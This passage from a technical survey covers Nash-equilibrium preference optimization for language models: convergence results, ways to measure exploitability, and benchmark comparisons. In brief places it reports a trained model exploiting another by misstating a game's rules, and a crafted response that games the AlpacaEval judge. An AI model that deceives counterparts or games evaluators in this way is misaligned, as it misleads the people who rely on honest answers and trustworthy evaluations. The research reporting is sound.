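Solving a whole game at every stage is expensive. Extragradient methods instead estimate the new policy with a trial step. In EGPO, each round

1. makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy, and
2. goes back to the current policy and updates it using win rates against the trial policy.

Optimistic methods avoid the second set of comparisons by extrapolating. They replace the latest win rates wₜ with 2wₜ − wₜ₋₁, which assumes the next change will equal the last one.

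Near the even mixture in the same cycle, with a step size of 5 and no penalty, plain self-play multiplies the KL distance by 1.23 per update. Solving for the new policy exactly multiplies it by 0.81, and the extragradient update multiplies it by 0.82. The factor for the optimistic update settles at about 0.64.

Zhou and colleagues add a penalty and allow for noise in the estimated win rates. With n responses and noise of variance σ², they prove that on average

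KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − sτ)ᵀ · KL(π\*_τ ‖ π₀) + 4σ² log(3n) / τ,

if s is at most 1 / (τ + 2n + 1). Convergence is linear down to a floor set by the noise. With exact updates and a penalty chosen to suit, the last policy also comes within ε of the original equilibrium after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε.

However, the constants in the bound are discouraging for text. With only 100 responses and τ = 0.01, the first term halves every 14,000 updates. To reduce the noise term to 0.01, a developer would need about 57,000 independent judgments per response in every update. EGPO may perform much better than the bound guarantees. In the paper's simulations with exact updates, it converged linearly and had its largest advantage at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty tested.

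### Linear convergence without a penalty

The optimistic update can also converge to the original equilibrium at a linear rate without a penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves this for preference games that have an equilibrium in which every response has positive probability. Earlier work also required that equilibrium to be unique. The linear rate starts after an initial phase, during which the policy may oscillate and the probabilities of some responses may fall close to zero before recovering.

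The rate depends on the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. In the earlier example with 100 people, the lottery gives one response only 2% of the time, so this factor is 8 in a million. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) explain that convergence can be slow because when a policy gives some actions almost no probability, even a large change in their estimated payoffs hardly changes the policy, so the update corrects very little. They prove that for zero-sum games in general, the linear rate can be exponentially small in the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability. This need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' polynomial bound, because preference games are a special symmetric case and that bound contains a second constant that depends on the game.

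Chen and colleagues tested the update on random games with 10 responses, storing the policy as a table, and with 100 responses, using a neural network. With tables, it converged linearly on every game, while methods with a penalty of 0.001 stopped improving at a gap set by the penalty. With networks, it still did best, while SPPO, MPO and an optimistic method that solves an inner problem each round failed to converge, even after an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that ten gradient steps per inner problem were too few. They lacked the computing resources to test a language model.

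The main guarantees compare as follows. "Original" means the equilibrium without a penalty, and "regularized" means the equilibrium with one.

| Method | Target | Policy that converges | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Original | Average | Gap ε in about 1/ε² rounds | Exact updates |
| Optimistic mirror descent | Original | Average | Gap ε in about 1/ε rounds | Exact updates |
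| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last | KL distance of order 1/T | Exact updates |
| MPO | Original | Last | None for the full process | Accurate solution of each stage |
| COMAL | Original | Last | None for the full process | Equilibrium uses every response |
| EGPO | Regularized | Last | Linear, down to a noise floor | Step size shrinks as responses are added |
| EGPO with a weak penalty | Original | Last | Gap ε in about 1/ε rounds | Exact updates, uniform reference policy |
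| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Linear after an initial phase | Exact updates, equilibrium uses every response |
| Proximal-point self-play | Regularized | Last | Gap ε in about 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴ comparisons | Well-behaved network gradients |

### What changes with a neural network

Most of these proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so a few gradient steps only approximate the intended update. EGPO avoids solving an inner optimization problem for each update by writing the update as a single gradient step. The two are equivalent only if responses are sampled uniformly, which would produce mostly gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model at a high temperature.

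The last row of the table comes from *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes policies with shared parameters. The paper first studies plain self-play with a KL penalty, a method whose gradients match those of Online IPO. Its convergence proof requires a sufficiently strong penalty. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the proof's constants put the required strength above 1, which would hardly let the policy move. The experiments use a penalty strength of 0.01 or less.

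Tiapkin and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the policy near its previous version. This makes the inner game more stable without changing the target, which is still the regularized Nash policy. Nash Prox, the practical form of the method, replaces the previous policy with a moving average of past parameters and makes the second penalty ten times as strong as the first. The proof covers the method with separate stages, but not the moving average. It also assumes that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. They verify this assumption for tabular policies and a restricted class of networks, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model.

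In a simulated game with 100 responses and context-dependent preferences, small networks trained with Nash Prox came closer to equilibrium, on average over 25 runs, than those trained with Online IPO, Nash-MD or EGPO. Online DPO diverged. EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilize training.

The assumption that an equilibrium uses every response is unrealistic for any language model. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to nonsense, so under the assumption nonsense would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium. The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The identity for moving reference policies still holds in these cases, so the assumption may be partly a limitation of the proofs.

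The theorems assume access to the true population preferences, or to unbiased estimates of them. With a learned judge, an algorithm can at best converge to the equilibrium of the judge's preferences.

### Tests on language models

The language model experiments compare win rates or scores, which are only indirect evidence of convergence. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts for three rounds. Harmfulness, as estimated by a separate model, fell from 6.37 to −11.38 on one dataset, and a fixed reference policy did worse than a moving one. But a moving reference also lets the model change more, which could lower the score without bringing the model closer to equilibrium.

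Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations, updating COMAL's reference policy every six. COMAL won 56.9% of the judge's comparisons with iterative IPO and 57.9% of those with INPO, even though its last checkpoint was compared with the best checkpoints of the other two methods. In a similar run with Llama-3-8B, it won 60.2% and 64.2%, but COMAL also switched to a stronger penalty partway through that run.

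These runs could not test whether COMAL escapes a cycle. The judge averaged the predictions of two Bradley–Terry reward models. If the two models' score differences between a pair of responses are a and b, the average σ(a)/2 + σ(b)/2 exceeds one half exactly when a + b is positive. The response with the higher total score therefore always wins the majority, so the judge's majorities cannot form a cycle.

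Zhou and colleagues used a Gemma-2-2B judge that takes both responses as input and so can represent cyclic preferences. Under this judge, EGPO's win rate was 53.3% to 56.0% against Nash-MD and 50.6% to 53.1% against MPO, depending on the checkpoints. The implementation mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Nash-MD beat the reference policy about 73% of the time when trained with the new loss, but only 55% with the policy-gradient version.

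Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox by training Gemma-3-4B and using a larger Gemma model as a separate judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with Online IPO and 53.4% with Online DPO, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the judge's choice changed with the order of the responses. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy was also a tenth as large in the selected Nash Prox run as in Online IPO, so the two methods had different target equilibria.

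## How can one measure how far a model is from equilibrium?

A policy's exploitability is the highest win rate any opponent can reach against it, minus one half. It is zero at the equilibrium of the preference game, where no opponent wins more than half of the comparisons. Exploitability is easy to compute when there are only a few possible responses, but researchers can only estimate it for a language model.

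### Exploitability and the duality gap

For a policy π,

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − ½.

The duality gap covers both players. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for any pair of policies as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. When both players use π, it becomes

gap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

Since P(π ≻ π₂) = 1 − P(π₂ ≻ π), the opponent that minimizes the gap's second term also maximizes its first. If that opponent wins a share w of the comparisons, the gap is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, which is twice the exploitability. Some papers omit the factor of two. The multiplayer gap that Wu and colleagues define for MNPO measures only one player's possible gain, so with two players it equals the exploitability.

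For one prompt, as with the maximal lottery, it is enough to check opponents that always give the same response. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote, a policy that always gives A does worst against an opponent that always gives C, which wins two thirds of the time. The exploitability is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the gap is 1/3. Against an even mixture of the three, each response wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2 of the time, so both measures are zero.

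With many prompts, the best opponent chooses its response to each prompt separately, so a single average win rate can hide how exploitable a model is. Suppose a model always gives A on two prompts that both have this cycle. An opponent that gives C on the first and B on the second wins two thirds of the comparisons on the first prompt and one third on the second, so the two models look equally good on average. The model's exploitability is still 1/6, because another opponent could give C on both prompts and win two thirds of all comparisons.

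### With a KL penalty

In the penalized game, P_τ replaces P in both definitions. The two players' payoffs still add up to one, so the gap is still twice the exploitability. Substituting the best reply to π, which is π′(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ), gives

exploitability_τ(π) = τ log Σ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ) + τ KL(π ‖ μ) − ½.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for the strongest opponent. Tiapkin and colleagues rely on a simpler form of the same quantity, τ KL(π ‖ π′), in a proof.

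The two versions can rank policies differently. For the same cycle, with a reference policy that gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the exploitabilities in percentage points are:

| Policy | No penalty | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| Reference policy | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Regularized Nash policy | 5.0 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 1.4 |

The reference policy is closer to equilibrium than the maximal lottery is under the penalized measure. A small gap in the penalized game therefore means that beating a policy would require a heavily penalized departure from the reference policy. The same policy may still be easy to beat when there is no penalty.

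The sum in the formula is an average over responses drawn from μ, so in principle a researcher could estimate it by sampling. But at τ = 0.01, a response that always wins has e⁵⁰ times the weight of one that wins half the time. A few very rare responses can dominate the sum, and a sample will probably contain none of them. The estimate is then too low.

### Searching for the best opponent

Without a penalty, computing the exact value requires finding the best of all possible responses. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to check. Any opponent a researcher finds gives a lower bound, since the best opponent wins at least as often.

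The bound holds only if the researcher measures the opponent's win rate on comparisons other than those used to choose the opponent. Suppose 64 candidate responses each truly win half the time, and a researcher estimates each win rate from 100 separate votes. The highest-scoring candidate will appear to win about 62% of the time by luck alone, and scoring it on new comparisons removes this bias.

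One can draw a short list of responses, have a judge compare every pair, and compute the exploitability exactly within the list. This tests whether an algorithm solved the game restricted to the list, but the best opponent may use a response not on it. Hosseini and colleagues identify this mismatch as the central difficulty in their proof for Best-of-Nash, whose gap within its own list is zero by construction. A response that the model gives once in 10,000 samples has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 64 candidates, however good it is.

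A best-of-n search uses the model's own samples to find an opponent. For each prompt, the researcher draws n candidates, estimates how often each one beats other samples from the model, and keeps the best. This method also underestimates how far the model is from equilibrium, because it considers only responses that the model already gives fairly often.

The candidate must be chosen before anyone sees the response it will face. Otherwise the opponent has an advantage that the game does not allow, and the estimate of exploitability is too high. In the cycle, an opponent who sees the response can answer A with C, B with A and C with B. It then wins two thirds of the time against the even mixture, although that mixture has zero exploitability. The Follower in the sequential game of Pásztor and colleagues has this advantage. They report that it improves responses from models it was not trained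 with, but this does not show that those models are exploitable in the preference game.

Letting the user pick from several responses has a similar effect. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that under the Luce model, no policy that gives one response can guarantee a win rate above 20% against an opponent that gives four.

A more ambitious approach is to freeze the model and train an opponent to beat it. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the frozen model doesn't change and the reward for a response is its win rate against that model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this in the game Liar's Poker, training a separate opponent for each position at the table against an AI player called Solly. Against more advanced versions of Solly, the trained opponent's average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round. The paper treats this as a lower bound because a better-trained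 opponent might win more.

How long the opponent trains can decide the result. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game. It did poorly for roughly the first 50 steps, then learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by misstating the rules. Stopping at step 40 would have made the larger model seem hard to exploit. In a preference game, the opponent never talks to the frozen model, so any such deception would have to deceive the judge.

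The method that needs the least compute is to compare existing models with each other and take each one's worst result against the rest of the pool. This tends to underestimate a model's distance from equilibrium, because the pool may not contain a strong opponent and its members weren't trained to beat that model.

### What researchers report for language models

Published estimates of exploitability for language models are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues, Tiapkin and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all plot a gap or exploitability for small synthetic games but report win rates for their language models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) constructs opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game, but uses them for training and evaluates its version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on benchmarks.

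Tables of win rates still imply lower bounds on how far a model is from equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues compared two checkpoints from each of six training methods, all started from Gemma-2-2B, on prompts about safety. For each method, the table below uses the checkpoint that was easier to beat.

| Model | Best win rate against it | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 77.4% | 27.4 points |
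| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 74.2% | 24.2 points |
| Online IPO, second variant | 66.2% | 16.2 points |
| Online IPO, mirror-descent variant | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| Nash-MD | 56.0% | 6.0 points |
| MPO | 53.1% | 3.1 points |
| EGPO | 49.4% | 0 |

Every other method did worst against EGPO. EGPO's own bound is zero because none of the other methods' checkpoints beat it, but a new opponent could raise that bound. The Nash Prox win rates of Tiapkin and colleagues similarly imply bounds of 44.3 points for the model before preference training, 6.3 for Online IPO and 3.4 for Online DPO.

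Fixed reference answers can serve as opponents too. Hosseini and colleagues compared models with the answers supplied in three datasets, using 100 prompts from each and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. On UltraFeedback, the supplied answers beat the base model 76.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win, so its exploitability was at least about 26 points. They beat Best-of-Nash 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie with only 100 prompts. On the summarization dataset, the base model beat the supplied answers 62.9% of the time, so this comparison can't show whether it is exploitable.

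Most of the exploitability in such results probably has little to do with cycles. A policy can be exploitable because it mixes good responses in the wrong proportions, but also because it writes worse responses than its opponent. After Tsai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with the practical version of DNO, GPT-4o's answers still beat the model's 81.6% of the time, adjusted for length. That implies an exploitability of roughly 32 points or more, although GPT-4o was also the judge. No training algorithm could be expected to close all of that gap with a 7-billion-parameter model.

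It is more useful to measure how much opponents of similar ability can exploit a model. Liu and colleagues limit the opponent to responses that the initial model can produce, but this excludes almost nothing. Training the opponent from the same initial model with a fixed amount of computation would be more informative. The result would depend on that amount, but researchers could still use it to compare algorithms.

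### Exploitability under the judge and under people

All the language model results above come from automated judges. If a judge estimates every population preference to within δ, then the estimates of each opponent's win rate and of the exploitability are also off by at most δ. But developers usually know only a judge's average error, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that the exploitability estimate is accurate.

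A construction by Hosseini and colleagues shows why. Suppose a model can give 100 responses, each equally likely at first. The judge predicts that 60% of people prefer y₁ to each of the others, and that the others tie with one another. This is right for every pair except y₁ and y₂, where 60% of people actually prefer y₂. Over random pairs of responses, the judge's root-mean-square error is only 0.3 percentage points. Yet a policy that always gives y₁ has an exploitability of zero when measured with the judge's predictions and 10 points when measured with people's actual preferences, and no amount of further testing with the same judge would reveal the difference.

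Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that optimizing a policy against a learned judge can systematically favor the responses that the judge overrates. If both the model and its opponents in the test learned from that judge, they may all favor those responses, which would make the measured gap too small.

The estimate can also be too high if an opponent wins by fooling the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a program that gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Taken at face value, this would give the benchmark's baseline model an exploitability of at least 36 points, but real users are unlikely to prefer a fixed text that ignores their question.

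Even without deliberate attacks, the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Ahmed and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, one with Nash-MD and one with a method designed to withstand errors in the preferences. Three outside judges compared the two on 1,000 posts. The second model won 70.8% of the comparisons according to DeepSeek-R1, 57.7% according to Gemma-4 and 49.2% according to Nemotron-3. The lower bound on the Nash-MD model's exploitability is therefore 20.8 points, 7.7 points or zero, depending on the judge.

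Ahmed and colleagues propose measuring a policy by its worst payoff over a set of plausible preferences. They tested this on 60 artificial preference cycles, each with one majority of 51.5% to 54% and two of 75% to 90%. An adversary could choose the opponent and change the preferences by a limited amount, large enough to reverse the narrow majority. The ordinary Nash policy's worst-case payoff was about 3.2 points below the best achievable. Their method removed 96% of that shortfall when the adversary's limit was the same in testing as in training. However, policies trained against large changes did worse than the ordinary Nash policy when the actual change was small.

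Formenti and colleagues instead search for the judge's mistakes. They train one model to write responses on which several preference models agree, and another to write alternatives on which those preference models disagree. On new prompts, the two trained models produced more comparisons that caused strong disagreement and reversed the true preference. However, the true preference came from a synthetic judge, and the method can miss errors that all the preference models share.

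The most direct check is to use an automated judge to search for an opponent that beats the model, then ask people to compare the two models' responses. If the opponent still wins more than half the time, its win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability under human preferences, even if the judge was unreliable. With 1,000 independent votes, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect an exploitability of five points. If the opponent loses, the search has probably found a flaw in the judge, and one can use the human votes to correct it.

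## Do the gains come from the game or from online data?

Game-based training raises benchmark scores a lot, but so does iterated DPO, which trains repeatedly on fresh samples and has no equilibrium objective. In the main SPPO and INPO experiments, iterated DPO achieved about half to four fifths of the game-based method's improvement over the starting model. The rest may come from the equilibrium objective, the loss function or more careful tuning.

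Online training uses responses sampled from the current model, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Fresh samples can help under any objective because the judge then compares responses the model currently gives, including its mistakes. The model can also learn the standards of a strong judge, or the abilities of a teacher that writes some of the responses. We can attribute gains to the game only if the methods being compared use the same sampling scheme, judge and teacher.

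### A fair comparison

Iterated DPO is the natural control. Like self-play, it collects fresh comparisons from the current model in each round, but it trains on them with the DPO loss. The updated model then serves as the reference policy for the next round. A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting model, prompts, judge, number of rounds and tuning effort. It would also repeat each training run to show how much the results vary by chance.

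Even this comparison would not fully isolate the effect of the game, because DPO on fresh samples may also approach the equilibrium. The equilibrium objective should make the most difference on prompts whose best responses form a cycle.

### The headline results

Most papers report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with fixed answers, usually from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows win rates after a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of answer length. The judge was GPT-5-mini for MNPO and GPT-4 Turbo for the others, so the MNPO row is not comparable with the rest.

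| Method | Starting model | Before training | DPO | Game-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | none | 38.8% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | 16.0% | 28.5% | 42.6% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | 50.2% | 54.4% | 57.3% |

The Mistral comparison is nearly fair. Wu and colleagues gave iterated DPO the same prompts and judge as SPPO, and tuned its settings to maximize the judge's win rates. SPPO still led by 4.3 points. But the company Snorkel had released a version of the same Mistral model trained with three rounds of DPO and this judge, and it scored 26.4%. SPPO led that model by 2.1 points, or 0.8 points without the length adjustment. The two DPO models differ by 2.2 points, so implementation details matter about as much as the choice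 between SPPO and DPO.

The judge can also improve results without any training. When the original Mistral model wrote 16 responses and the judge picked one, the win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%, a gain nearly half as large as SPPO's.

Chen and colleagues ran iterated DPO and IPO with SPPO's exact generation and training procedure and changed only the loss, which is the right design for this question. They report that S-SPPO beat both. However, S-SPPO also corrects the judge's overconfidence about similar responses, which could help even without an equilibrium objective.

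INPO has the largest lead over DPO, at 14.1 points. Both methods started from the same model and used the same judge, but Zhang and colleagues describe a search over five step sizes for INPO and no search for DPO. INPO's lead was only 6.4 points when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. In that experiment SPPO scored 39.2%, 3.8 points more than DPO.

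Wu and colleagues describe three rounds of training for MNPO, but they do not give the number of rounds for DPO in the main text. MNPO led DPO by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and by 6.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. Wu and colleagues stress that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its score of 3.3% corresponds to one problem out of 30.

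DNO's best-known result is a length-adjusted win rate of 33% for a 7-billion-parameter model after six rounds. Tsai and colleagues note that GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the teacher's responses and rated the candidates in that run. They also list a smaller run in which DNO reached 25.0% without length adjustment, compared with 18.2% for offline DPO. In that comparison, the freshness of the data differs as well as the method.

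SimPO, an offline method related to DPO, uses neither a game nor repeated rounds, but it can score just as well. Tsai and colleagues cite a length-adjusted score of 44.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO. This is higher than SPPO or INPO achieved from the same model, although the training data and tuning were different.

### Gains where cycles are impossible

INPO also beat iterated DPO, 37.6% to 28.3%, when Zhang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge. This judge's preferences always follow a single score, so they cannot form cycles. About two thirds of INPO's original lead remained, and handling cycles cannot explain that part.

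The loss function may explain some of it. Both methods trained on the best and worst of eight responses, but INPO's squared loss gives each pair a finite target, while DPO's loss keeps pushing the two responses apart. INPO's penalty for leaving the original model seems less important, because removing it lowered the score by only one or two points.

Game-based methods are not the only ones that can benefit from general preferences. Replacing the reward model with a pairwise judge raised INPO's AlpacaEval score by 5.0 points and DPO's by only 0.2, but on Arena-Hard DPO gained 5.4 points and INPO 3.1. These gains may have come from a more accurate judge, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the pairwise judge outperformed the reward model on RewardBench. In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that replacing a Bradley–Terry judge with a vector preference model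 raised raw win rates while the training method stayed the same.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports three training runs for each setting, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using a reward model as the judge during training. DENPO is the paper's own game-based method, and XPO is a form of online DPO that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses. The table gives average length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

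| Method | Default step size | Eight times the default |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | 53.7% | 30.2% |
| DENPO | 52.0% | 58.3% |

XPO scored 47.1% and the starting model 34.8%. INPO beat XPO by 6.6 points at its default step size but fell below the starting model at the largest one. The paper describes a search over four step sizes for INPO and DENPO, but no such search for XPO.

Across the repeated runs, scores at the same setting varied by chance, typically with a standard deviation of about two points. If other experiments vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly three points, which is about the size of MNPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval.

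### A re-implementation of DNO

The practical version of DNO is iterated DPO with a special way of choosing pairs. Tsai and colleagues, Wu and colleagues in the SPPO paper, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* all describe it as a form of iterated DPO.

The DPO loss closely approximates DNO's original loss only after a rescaling. Multiplying the win rates and η by the same number c leaves the ideal update unchanged, because only their ratio matters. With c = 10, a difference of 0.5 between two responses' original win rates gives a target of σ(5) = 0.993, which is close enough to 1 for the approximation to be good. But DNO's practical version uses ratings from a language model, and a large gap in ratings need not mean a large gap in win rates. The DPO loss also ignores the size of a pair's gap once the pair is in the dataset. The main difference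 from ordinary iterated DPO is therefore which pairs the model learns from.

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented this version in 2024 and published the results in 2026. They split about 64,000 prompts among three rounds. For each prompt, the model in training (the student) wrote five responses and GPT-4o (the teacher) wrote one. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. Each response rated at least 5 formed a pair with every response rated at least two points lower. A one-point gap was enough when a student response beat the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to favor its own writing. Later rounds also trained on some pairs from earlier ones.

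The next table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. These numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on highly rated answers | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, one round | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, two rounds | 41.6% | 13.6% |
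| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

Llama made more than half of its gain in the first round, before the method had sampled anything from an updated model, while Mistral made most of its gain later. Offline DPO was trained on the dataset's own answers, many of them from models weaker than GPT-4o, so DNO's lead over it may partly come from a better teacher model.

Online DPO, the most relevant control, finished below the starting model on Llama, at 29.9%, as did SPPO, at 31.3%. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for these methods and draw no conclusions about them. Their study therefore shows that DNO's procedure can improve two more models, but not whether it beats well-tuned online DPO.

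They also removed parts of the procedure, using a separate set of Llama runs:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| No replay of old pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Teacher always marked as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |

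The run without replay started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a comparison run from that same checkpoint, so the length-adjusted drops range from about 6 to 10 points. Student wins may matter because the student catches up with the teacher. By the third round of the main Llama run, a student response beat the teacher's in 7,602 new pairs and lost in 6,057. Always marking the teacher as the winner would teach the student to avoid some of its best responses.

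Most of these losses nearly disappear in the raw win rates. The length adjustment raised the score of the full procedure, which produced the longest responses, and lowered the scores of all the other versions. This is surprising for a correction meant to offset a preference for long answers. Tsai and colleagues caution that they have not validated the adjustment for responses this long. Without teacher responses, the model keeps 43% of its improvement by the adjusted measure but 86% by the raw one, so how much the teacher matters depends heavily on which measure is right.

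Other choices made little difference. Varying the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to seven changed the adjusted win rate by at most 2.1 points. Raising the minimum rating gap from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The run with a minimum gap of two scored 37.7%, about six points below the full procedure in the table, which used the same gap but a different training script and step limit. Differences in implementation can therefore be as large as some of the effects in the table, and chance could also contribute because each setting was run only once.

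### One model as teacher and judge

GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the training data, supplied the benchmark's fixed answers and judged the final comparisons. In each round, its responses won between 23% and 67% of the new training pairs. A student could therefore raise its score by imitating GPT-4o's style, even if people would not find its answers better.

Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and others that measured how much judges favor student models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when one model generated the data and another from the same family judged the results. These figures come from other experiments, so one cannot simply subtract them from DNO's gains.

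Replacing GPT-4o as the rater reduced the gains but did not eliminate them. The Llama student kept 62% of its length-adjusted gain when Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses, and the Mistral student kept 82% when Mistral Large rated them. But GPT-4o was still the final judge, and Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's responses in these runs.

Another warning sign is that the average Mistral response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds. Tsai and colleagues had no human raters, so they could not check whether people wanted the extra text. They recommend using a judge from outside the GPT family and comparing answers of equal length.

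### What fresh samples contribute

The COMAL experiments estimate the value of fresh samples more directly. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with IPO, once with all responses sampled from the starting model and once with the responses refreshed six times during one pass through the same prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, refreshing raised the AlpacaEval score from 48.7% to 50.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 38.9% to 43.8%.

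With Qwen2.5-7B, the iterated version scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher than the single round, though it could make up to three passes through the prompts. On both models and both benchmarks, iterative IPO, INPO and COMAL scored within about three points of one another. Iterative IPO is also a form of self-play, so these similar scores do not rule out a benefit from the game. But the judge used in training could not produce cyclic preferences, so better handling of cycles cannot explain the gains.

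Tiapkin and colleagues come closest to comparing equilibrium methods with online DPO on equal terms. They trained every method from the same starting model, with the same prompts and judge, and used a separate model to judge the results. Online DPO won 52.8% of its comparisons with online IPO, even though online IPO targets the regularized equilibrium and online DPO does not. Nash Prox beat both by modest margins. All three methods won between 93.3% and 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, so online DPO achieved nearly all of the improvement without an equilibrium objective.

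Other studies also found that online data matters. According to Tsai and colleagues, Yunhao Tang and others found in 2024 that better data coverage or quality could not by itself explain the advantage of online training, and concluded that sampling from the current model was decisive. In 2025, Lanchantin and others found that semi-online training, in which the model that generates responses is updated only every few steps, did about as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. This suggests that methods such as DNO lose little by collecting their samples in large batches.

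But fresh samples contain only what the current model is likely to write. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that, because of this, INPO stays far from equilibrium in some games unless its number of samples grows roughly as exp(1/(4τ)), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. At τ = 0.0025, the value in the paper's default runs, that is about 10⁴³ samples.

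Such a gap can arise if, for example, everyone prefers y to the usual response but the reference policy gives y only once in 100 billion samples. At τ = 0.01, the regularized equilibrium gives y almost every time, but a training run of half a million samples will almost certainly never include y. A neural network might still learn to give y by generalizing from similar responses, but it isn't guaranteed to.

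The paper's theoretical method, ENPO, adds a second policy trained to search for responses on which the existing data leave the most room for disagreement. Another term keeps the main policy close to its recent samples. ENPO's guarantee avoids the exponential growth, but the number of judgments per round grows roughly as the cube of the round number. DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the computationally demanding search with an approximation. The paper cites a similar result for online DPO, so the underlying problem is not specific to games.

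### Whether the benchmarks could detect an equilibrium

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed set of answers, so they do not test whether a model is hard to beat. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and the fixed answer is A. A model that always gives C wins 67% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins only 50%, even though no opponent can beat it more than half the time. Liu and colleagues note that Arena-Hard's fixed baseline does not fully match COMAL's objective.

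It is also unclear how many test prompts have cycles among their best responses. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on at most 8.5% of AlpacaEval instructions. If 8.5% of prompts had a cycle that included the fixed answer, and the judge were certain of every verdict, then replacing a response that always loses to the fixed answer with the equilibrium on those prompts would raise the average score across all prompts by about four points. Cycles may be more common among larger sets of responses, but this rough estimate is far below INPO's 14-point lead over DPO.

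The training data in many of these experiments could not contain cycles either. MNPO and DENPO used reward models, and DNO used numerical ratings. SPPO's judge and INPO's pairwise judge can produce cycles, but INPO chose the best response with a knockout tournament. If the top three responses form a cycle, the tournament still returns one winner, which can depend on the order of the matches.

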